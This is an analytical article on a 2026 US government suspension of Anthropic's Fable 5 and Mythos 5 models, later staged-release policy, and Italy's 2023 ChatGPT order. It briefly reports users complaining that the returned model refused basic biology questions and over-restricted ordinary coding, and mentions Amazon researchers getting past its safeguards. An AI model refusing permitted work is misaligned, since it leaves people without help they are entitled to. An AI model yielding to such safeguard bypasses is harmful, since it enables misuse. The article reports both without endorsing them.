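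Hua also looked at five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, where a larger sample gives a narrower interval. After programmers moved to the newer model, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). This is weaker evidence about cause because the programmers chose when to switch, but it also shows no gain from the newer model. Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. Hua attributes the missing gain in merge rate to programmers mostly giving AI tools jobs that the older model could already do.

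### Why this does not show that sudden shutdowns are cheap

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, long enough for a programmer to try it but hardly long enough for a company to rebuild a product around it and drop whatever it used before. The same order six months later would have affected many more people who relied on the model.

Hua also leaves out the days when the lack of warning would have hurt most. The analysis skips from the time of the order to Monday 15 June, because a pull request opened just after a switch can contain code from the old model. That makes sense for comparing two models, but the estimate would miss the time a programmer lost if her job failed halfway through on Friday night and she spent Saturday redoing it with Opus 4.8. Hua measured the effect of going without Fable 5 for about two weeks, which gives little idea of how much a few days' notice would have saved.

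A close substitute, Opus 4.8, also stayed available, and 74.6% of the group's credited pull requests during the suspension named it. If Lutnick's letter had covered every Claude model, these programmers would have had to switch suppliers. The rush to Opus 4.8 may have slowed it down for the comparison group. That wouldn't distort a comparison of the two models, as Hua argues, but it would make the suspension look less harmful than it was.

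Over 90% of pull requests were merged with or without Fable 5, so the merge rate had little room to change. Merging was also a lenient test. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged their own work 95% of the time, and in 90% of cases nobody else had approved it. The typical wait was under half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but not how long the work took or whether the code was good. If developers had to spend an extra evening on the same change without Fable 5, the merge rate would stay the same.

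Automated tests give a little information about quality. In the sampled work of Fable 5 users, the rate of test and build failures was 6.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (0.1 to 12.8), the opposite of what we would expect if losing it had hurt quality. But this figure deserves little weight, because Hua had no comparison group for it and the failure rate ranged from 8% to 40% across periods.

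Finally, Hua could see only a small part of these programmers' work. About 7% of their pull requests during the suspension credited Claude, and only 84 of the 253 programmers active then opened one that did. When Hua reran the analysis on all their pull requests, the estimate fell to +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). Fable 5 accounted for only 2% of those in July, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

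### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, claimed a far larger loss. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Its software developers include Canadian nationals working from Canada, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. The letter was written to exclude people like them, so they would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had kept it running for Americans.

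Legion told the court that it had lost "the latest tool" at the centre of its development and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions. It asked the judge to set the order aside and, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement in the meantime.

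A US court normally grants that kind of preliminary order only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, so Legion had a legal reason to call its harm irreparable. That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that Legion had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days and could still use Opus 4.8. Legion argued that AI moves too fast for a company to win back ground lost during a suspension. But every competitor that used Fable 5 lost it at the same time, so Legion could have fallen behind mainly those that had built on another supplier's models. The passages that Bloomberg and NDTV quote from the complaint give no dollar figure for the loss.

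*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, so the case ended without a judgment on whether the order was lawful or the harm was real. Legion took 11 days to sue, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A customer is unlikely to get a ruling before such a short suspension ends, but Lutnick kept the power to impose another.

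Anthropic was not a party to the suit. When reporters asked about it, the company repeated that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. At the time, it was negotiating the return of both models in talks that did not include its customers, and it had reason to avoid a fight in court.

### Security teams and the open letter

People who defend computer networks lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The signatories addressed it to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Reports differ on the number of signatories because people kept signing. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*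 (2026) counted over 40 on the evening of Sunday 14 June, and Axios counted nearly 150 by Tuesday.

Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*, describes the signatories' two main arguments. First, they said that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many signatories regularly used other models for the same work. Second, they said it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason while adversaries were advancing. They estimated that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones and thought that China's government probably had better models than the public ones. They asked the government to withdraw the order and wanted it to assess AI risks through an open and scientific process in future.

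SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports two people's criticism of the letter. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway, because Anthropic kept it for its Glasswing partners. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who himself opposed the order, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down what it could do.

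Korman is right about the tension, but the two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a tool can be the best available by a small margin. If the margin is small, though, defenders lost little and could do most of the same work with the remaining tools. The letter therefore makes a better case that the order achieved little than that it did great damage. Ordinary security teams lost only Fable 5, whose filters already blocked much cybersecurity work. The Glasswing partners lost more. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos back in late June.

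The signatories' worry about the future may have mattered more. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". If companies expect punishment when a model finds vulnerabilities, they may remove that ability, while attackers can still use models from other countries. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who had read Amazon's findings, said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, because the classifier that Anthropic added to get the order lifted also blocks some harmless coding and debugging.

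The shutdown also interrupted safety testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute's staff had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If they couldn't work on the model during the suspension, the order delayed some of the people best placed to find the next jailbreak.

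### Europe and India

The European Commission had secured EU access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of negotiation. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was assessing Anthropic's statement, and the EU said the episode reinforced "Europe's need for technological sovereignty". The order gave the Commission an example to use for a policy it already had. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* notes that the Commission had also announced measures in June to make Europe less dependent on American and Asian technology.

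India had more users at stake. It was the second-largest market for Anthropic's consumer service after the United States, with about 6% of worldwide use, and Indians used Claude for software development more than for almost anything else. Two founders of Indian AI companies told Hindustan Times that the shutdown showed why India needed its own models. Abhishek Upperwal of Soket AI wanted the government to "double down" on its national AI programme, and Ganesh Gopalan of Gnani.ai said that countries could not rely only on foreign-controlled systems. Both would benefit from such a policy, though they may still be right. The letter applied equally to engineers in Bangalore and Beijing, and neither customers nor allied governments could do anything about it that Friday night.

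These reactions show a loss of trust, which might eventually cost American developers more than the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 did. That would depend on whether governments and companies later spent money on alternatives, which statements from the first days can't show.

### Complaints after the return

Within days of the model's return on 1 July, some users were complaining that it refused basic questions about biology and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. The coding complaint fits Anthropic's warning that some routine work would go to Opus 4.8. The biology complaint is harder to blame on the order, because Anthropic had trained the new classifier to recognise a cybersecurity technique, and Fable 5 had blocked certain biology questions since its launch. People who had used the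 model for only three days in June may not have run into those blocks before.

Subscribers also objected to a cap on their use of Fable 5. According to Hua, they could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* instead describes the 50% cap as a planned change that Anthropic postponed, extending full access for paying subscribers to 12 July. In both accounts the cap was Anthropic's own, and nothing suggests that the government asked for it.

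These limits may help to explain why so few of Hua's programmers went back. Fable 5 appeared in 82.3% of their credited pull requests before the suspension but only 26.9% afterwards. Anthropic's launch of a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June and the 4 July holiday may also have contributed. The later figure is low partly because one programmer, whose custom credit line named no model, produced more than a quarter of the July total. Without that person's contribution, the share would be about 37%, still less than half the level before the suspension. Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, because users are unusually enthusiastic in a model's first three days.

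### Share prices and the planned listing

The open letter's signatories also said that the order had "created market uncertainty", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Share prices are a weak test of this claim because Anthropic had no listed shares. The letter also arrived on a Friday after the US stock market had closed, so investors could not react until Monday 15 June.

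| Date | Share or index | Change | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | S&P 500 | +1.65% | Hopes of a US–Iran peace deal |
| 15 June | Nasdaq | Over +3% | Hopes of a US–Iran peace deal |
| 15 June, midday | Zhipu (Hong Kong) | +27.99% | New model, higher price target from JPMorgan |
| 15 June, midday | MiniMax (Hong Kong) | −2.17% | JPMorgan downgrade |
| 16 June | S&P 500 | −0.57% | Pause after the rally, US interest-rate decision due |
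| 16 June | Nasdaq | −1.15% | Pause after the rally, US interest-rate decision due |

The American figures come from The Straits Times' *Nasdaq and S&P 500 slip while Dow hits record close*. The Nasdaq rose by over 3% as investors responded to the prospect of peace with Iran. Any effect of the order was too small to see beside that response, so these index figures give no reliable estimate of what the order cost.

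Zhipu, a Chinese developer of AI models, looks like a better case. Its shares rose by as much as 48% during the day, according to Bloomberg's *Zhipu shares soar 48% after JPMorgan picks Chinese firm as AI winner*. Charu Chanana, a strategist at Saxo Markets, told Bloomberg that investors were rewarding the contrast between Anthropic's forced restriction and Zhipu's decision to open its latest model more widely. But that decision could have raised the shares even without the suspension. Zhipu had opened the model, GLM-5.2, to all subscribers of its coding service on Saturday evening and promised to publish the weights within the week, according to etnet's *AI大模型概念股｜美禁外國人用Anthropic最新AI模型，智譜即宣布GLM5.2全量開放股價飆升，比MINIMAX更值博？* (2026). JPMorgan had also raised its target for the shares from HK$950 to HK$1,400.

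If investors expected customers to leave Anthropic for Chinese models in general, shares in Zhipu's rival MiniMax should have gained too. They rose by almost 9% early in the day and then fell. But JPMorgan had just downgraded MiniMax, so comparing the two stocks can't isolate the order's effect either.

Later in June, Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.9% after Anthropic accused it of illicitly accessing a Claude model, and Xiaomi and Baidu each lost more than 3%. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in Business Standard's *Alibaba Group slides to 16-month low amid Anthropic's AI accusations*, thought that the order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 signalled a more aggressive US policy and that Chinese models now faced a higher risk of an American ban. Investors could reasonably believe both that the order would send customers to Chinese developers and that it might lead to a ban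 on those developers' models. We can't tell from a single day's share prices how much weight they gave to each.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, discusses the same problem for two Chinese model releases. Other news can hide an event's effect as well as exaggerate it, so the effect may be larger or smaller than the price change over a few days. Taboga also records that Zhipu lost 35.1% of its value between 15 and 17 July, around the launch of a rival Chinese model, Kimi K3. Because Zhipu's share price can move this much when a competitor releases a product, it is a poor measure of the effect of a US export order.

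The suspension also came at an awkward time for Anthropic's owners. Bove reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had recently filed for a stock market listing. Bove argues that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the listing, which would also carry the risk of another shutdown. This is plausible, because buyers of the shares would have to consider that an official could turn off the company's best product in an evening. But the May valuation predates the order, so it can't show how much that risk lowered the price. To study the market in July, Taboga uses futures tied to Anthropic's value that trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, but warns that thin trading may limit what they reveal.

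On 22 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the chipmaker Micron announced a multi-year agreement to supply Anthropic with memory, and it had also invested in the company, according to Hindustan Times' *US stocks close mixed*. The companies had probably negotiated most of the deal before the order, so it suggests only that Micron didn't consider the shutdown a reason to pull out.

### Did customers move to other models?

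The Chinese broker Orient Securities predicted that China's leading developers would gain customers from Anthropic. Sing Tao Headline's *Anthropic下架新模型 有利国产替代憧憬 智谱曾升逾47% 大幅跑赢MiniMax* (2026) reported the forecast on the first trading day after the suspension, too early for there to be much evidence for it.

Hua's records allow a partial test of whether programmers left Anthropic. Before the launch, about 6.7% of the group's pull requests credited Claude. The share rose to 16.5% while Fable 5 was available, returned to 6.7% during the suspension and was 8.1% afterwards. If many of these programmers had left Anthropic altogether, the share should have fallen below its level before the launch. It didn't, which, together with the move to Opus 4.8, suggests that most stayed with the same supplier. The test is seriously limited, though, because when a pull request credits no model, Hua can't tell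 whether its author used Claude, a Chinese model or no AI at all. People who write code with Anthropic's own tool are also probably among the least likely to leave. A company in Delhi or Frankfurt choosing a supplier for the next five years might have decided differently.

Even a jump in the use of Chinese models that June would be hard to attribute to the suspension. GLM-5.2 was new and far cheaper than Fable 5, so some customers would have tried it whatever Lutnick had done. Taboga lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and Fable 5 at $50. The use of Chinese and open-weight models had also been rising sharply since early 2025, while the use of closed models kept growing too.

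A fair test would take customers who had been using Fable 5, track their use of every available supplier, and compare it with that of similar customers who had not used Fable 5. Demand for Chinese models was strong that summer. In July, Kimi K3 attracted so many customers that its developer, Moonshot AI, had to pause new subscriptions, but by then Fable 5 had been back for two weeks.

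## Staged release under government review: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and the 30-day window

Limiting a model before launch takes nothing away from people who already rely on it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user types. Worried about misuse, OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters first and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, last. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the time between releases let OpenAI study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August that year, OpenAI planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but said a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. Neither changed it, and by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although it found text from larger models harder to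 detect and acknowledged it couldn't know of every threat.

The lack of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was harmless all along, or that the delay gave people time to prepare. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he liked the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that AI developers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. OpenAI couldn't reverse any stage because it was publishing the weights, whereas the developer of a hosted model can go back a stage if something goes wrong.

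### Mythos Preview and the Glasswing partners

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a hosted model, Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and had worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, explains that the company would therefore offer it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

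Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this restriction. The same document rates the catastrophic risks that the policy covers, such as help with biological weapons, as low. Anthropic was using its own judgement, so no published rule set out what would end the restriction. The company did not name a condition until May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme's first weeks. Anthropic said it would release models of this class to everyone once it had developed "far stronger safeguards".

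Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firm CrowdStrike. Over 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted to give these defenders a head start. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other developers would have similar models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

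By 22 May the partners had together found over 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Repairing flaws took much longer than finding them, at least in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
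|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the 530 flaws without checking them first, because maintainers had asked to receive them immediately. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives a broader count of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, or about 6%.

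The security writer Bruce Schneier found these figures "fishy". In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is normal practice, since publication would help attackers, and Anthropic has promised more detail once patches are widely installed. Anthropic attributes the low number of patches partly to timing, because the software industry usually allows 90 days between finding a flaw and publishing it, and most of that period had not yet passed. It also concedes that volunteer maintainers can't keep up, and that some asked it to slow down. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only flaws already patched.

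If repairs are the slow step, the head start was short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. The usual 90 days would have lasted until July even for a flaw reported on the day of that announcement. Fable 5's filters had to provide the rest of the protection. Yet on 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release. It had been testing Fable 5's safeguards with officials for weeks by then, so it may have changed its mind because of the results. Outsiders could not follow that decision, and a company planning its defences around the 2 June statement would have had a week to adjust.

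By choosing which organisations to put on its list, Anthropic also decided who could defend themselves first. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Meanwhile, a regional hospital outside the list had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software it used.

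The argument for giving only a few organizations access is that when they fix flaws in widely used software, they protect everyone who runs it, including people who never use the model. Anthropic estimates that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The argument works for Firefox, whose users benefit from Mozilla's repairs. But a company that wrote its own payroll system gets little protection this way, because no Glasswing partner will inspect that system.

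*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly so that testers could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access. Anthropic instead chose Glasswing's members itself, in consultation with US officials. One launch partner, Amazon, is also a large investor in Anthropic.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber and access by verification

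OpenAI kept its main model, GPT-5.5, publicly available after releasing it in late April, but limited what users could make it do. On 7 May it opened a limited preview of a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to people who defend critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the variant was trained mainly to refuse less and isn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

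The post illustrates the three levels of access with a security flaw that its discoverers had already published. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write working attack code and offers help with detection and repair. For verified defenders in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, GPT-5.5 writes the code for use in a test environment but won't run the attack against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live system, because security firms do this when a client hires them to test its defences. OpenAI verifies GPT-5.5-Cyber users more strictly and watches their accounts more closely. It recommends GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most security work.

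Far more people could qualify under this arrangement. Neowin notes that OpenAI had opened the previous version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers while Anthropic kept Mythos for a select few. But anyone can already use the underlying model, so OpenAI's protection depends on its filters and identity checks. A user who gets past the filters has most of what GPT-5.5-Cyber would offer, whereas an attacker seeking to use Mythos Preview would first have had to get into a partner's account.

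OpenAI's model also shortened Anthropic's head start. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, though one major test put Mythos narrowly ahead. So OpenAI had a close rival on general sale, with filters, about two weeks after Anthropic judged its own model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic had forecast that many companies would release such models in six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. One release by OpenAI doesn't refute that forecast, but it does mean that one company can hold back a capability only until another company releases a model that has it.

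### The executive order of 2 June

A government can ask every developer to wait, which no single company can do. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, issued by the White House, gave US agencies 60 days to design a procedure for this. It has four steps:

1. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
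2. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The 30-day window comes before the release to partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage may last. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March, its partners could have it by 31 March, but the public might wait until May. News reports of a 30-day wait before "broader release" therefore understate how long the public could wait.

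The 30-day window was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order doesn't explain why it settled on 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a review window could catch weaknesses earlier, but warns that the time may be too short, the criteria may be too narrow and important developers may decline to take part. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about the models would attract attackers.

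Fable 5's launch suggests that even a longer window might not have been enough. Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards within days of the launch, despite weeks of government and outside testing. Some weaknesses appear only when many people use a model in different ways. Releasing a model to partners first might therefore reveal more than extra weeks of government testing, provided the partners try to break the safeguards as well as use the model for their own work.

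Companies that stay out face no penalty. However, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect that these companies could be worse placed to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves. The lawyers also advise customers to plan for later launches. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models voluntarily before launch, which the lawyers describe as a more established government role than the American one.

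### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 approved partners

OpenAI was ready to launch its next models before the agencies had finished designing the procedure. It told the government about its plans, and the government asked it to start with a small group. On 26 June it opened a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised general release "in the coming weeks" and objected to this kind of government process becoming the long-term default.

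About 20 partners got access, but accounts differ on how much say the government had in who they were. OpenAI's announcement mentions only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the process as sending names and receiving feedback. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. The difference probably mattered little, because OpenAI was unlikely to give the model to a customer officials had just objected to.

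CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz reports that chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part. The administration approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Outsiders can't judge whether those days made Sol safer without knowing what the reviewers' concerns were.

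OpenAI gave its own safety reason for starting with a limited preview. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack but had not assembled a complete one, so it fell below the level that OpenAI's rules call critical. The company added that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. But Altman wrote that day that OpenAI had planned an "open access launch" and was limiting the preview at the government's request, which suggests that OpenAI's own doubts would not have delayed the public release.

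| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the limit | 13 days | Between 18 and 19 days |
| Public use beforehand | None | Three days |
| Access during the limit | About 20 partners | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| What other people lost | An earlier start with a new model | A model they were already using |
| Nearest substitute from the same company | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Form of the limit | A request | A licence requirement with criminal penalties |

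Sol's limit was five or six days shorter than Fable 5's and disrupted much less. Nobody's program stopped working on 26 June, because nobody outside the preview had built one on Sol. The public learned of the model and the limit on the same day. In a suspension, that would mean no notice, but here it mattered little except to customers who had scheduled work around an expected launch.

The delay still cost users money. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so for 13 days people paid twice as much as they needed to for similar work. Holding Terra back while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale had no obvious security benefit for the public, although OpenAI reported that all three new models had improved at cyber tasks.

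The approved list also gave some companies an advantage over their competitors. When Fable 5 went offline, every business using it lost access at once. But if only one of two rival software firms was among OpenAI's 20 partners, it had a better model for almost two weeks while the other waited. The value of those two weeks is hard to estimate because a delayed launch leaves no former users to study, whereas Hua could study programmers who had lost Fable 5.

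### Has voluntary review become licensing?

The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, but several critics think the government created one anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the Sol preview began, calls the result de facto licensing and says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to pass. Roytburg and Nolan report a similar argument from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, who describes an "informal" regime without consistent rules.

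*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, gives the most detailed version of the argument, based on the sequence of events. Under the order, review was supposed to be voluntary, but ten days after it was issued, Lutnick's export controls forced Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit Sol, which launched publicly only after officials had given it "the green light", in the words of an Axios report Conner quotes. He concludes that a company can't freely refuse a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's product.

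OpenAI was legally free to refuse. As far as is known, nobody sent it a letter or threatened it with prosecution. It called cooperation the "strongest path" to a broad release, which it got within two weeks. The administration also denies that it imposes export controls lightly. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats a senior official's remark to Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work ...". OpenAI had other reasons to keep officials happy. Altman confirmed in July that the company was still discussing a possible government shareholding.

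But the official's remark supports the critics as much as it answers them. If the government imposes export controls when a company won't cooperate, every later request carries the possibility of them. Kessler, the export control chief, implied as much to Congress in July.

The order's refusal of licensing covers only "this section", and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls. The order therefore doesn't make the letter to Anthropic unlawful. A developer who read both would reasonably ask permission.

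The critics are probably right about the practical effect on the largest American developers, although one model's launch isn't much evidence. They have an even stronger case that this is worse than ordinary licensing. An applicant for a normal licence can read the criteria and appeal a refusal, but OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline for officials to answer, and no formal way to contest a refusal.

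Informal approval also leaves room for favouritism. Conner imagines officials treating the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats. Nobody has shown that officials chose any of Sol's partners for political reasons, but Conner argues that they could do so in secret. He still accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review.

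### The framework nobody has published

The agencies finished the procedure by their deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. But CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official had confirmed a meeting with industry for 4 August.

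In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text of the review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed it for selected technology companies and had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September, as did *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) on 13 October. By early December there was no sign that the White House had released it.

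Secrecy helps large firms because a laboratory whose staff attended the August meeting can plan a launch around the rules, while a start-up has to guess or ask. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered. Developers outside the United States may also hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

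The White House could publish the framework's steps, deadlines and rules for choosing partners without revealing any test questions. The order calls for a classified process only for the tests, and it describes the framework separately, as something agencies design with developers. There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, because published questions would let a developer train its model to pass and might show attackers which abilities worry the NSA most.

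Most start-ups probably lose little under the arrangement, because few of them build models capable enough to qualify and the large laboratories bear most of the burden of review. This defence of the arrangement is less convincing for developers of open-weight models, who can't recall a release if the government objects afterwards. They have the most reason to want the rules beforehand, but officials mostly left them out.

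The secrecy affects foreign governments too. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with them. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access that let it test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

In the autumn the White House put more emphasis on companies checking themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement, signed by six companies on 29 September, that commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Trump called it "self-policing". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and the signatories agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the announced dates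 concerns how long a new model must wait before release.

It is therefore hard to tell how the framework has affected launches. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal wiki at mythos.one and a weak source, dates the general release of Fable 5.1 to 1 September. A full 30-day review would have had to start by 2 August, the day after the agencies' deadline, or earlier if partners were to get access before the public. Fable 5.2 followed in November, which left enough time for a review but doesn't show that one took place. No public account says when the government received either model, so developers may have used the whole 30 days, a few of them or none.

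Staged access has continued after the emergency that led to it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is again limited to vetted organisations, while everyone else gets Fable 5.2. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access through verification programmes. This is closer to OpenAI's arrangement in May than to the original Glasswing list of about 50 organisations.

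## Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT

Three years before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, Italy's data protection authority acted just as suddenly against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 the authority, known as Garante Privacy, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It announced the order the next day, with immediate effect, in a statement reproduced by VareseNews (2023), and opened an investigation at the same time. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks. Users there got a day's notice at most.

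### An urgent order from one official

The case began on 20 March, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers could also have seen subscribers' names, e-mail addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority later fined OpenAI, lists the wider objections behind the order. The authority thought OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on it. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although it meant the service for people over 13.

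A panel of four normally makes the authority's decisions. In an emergency the president can act alone, but the order lapses unless the panel confirms it within a month, as Il Foglio (2023) explains. The president, Pasquale Stanzione, used this procedure, and the panel confirmed the order on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database. OpenAI had 20 days to send a written reply, but it had to comply with the order during that time.

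Stanzione's order restricted the use of data but did not require OpenAI to close ChatGPT. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, though, so OpenAI had little choice but to shut it down. Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI could limit the shutdown to one country, because the order depended on people's location, not their nationality.

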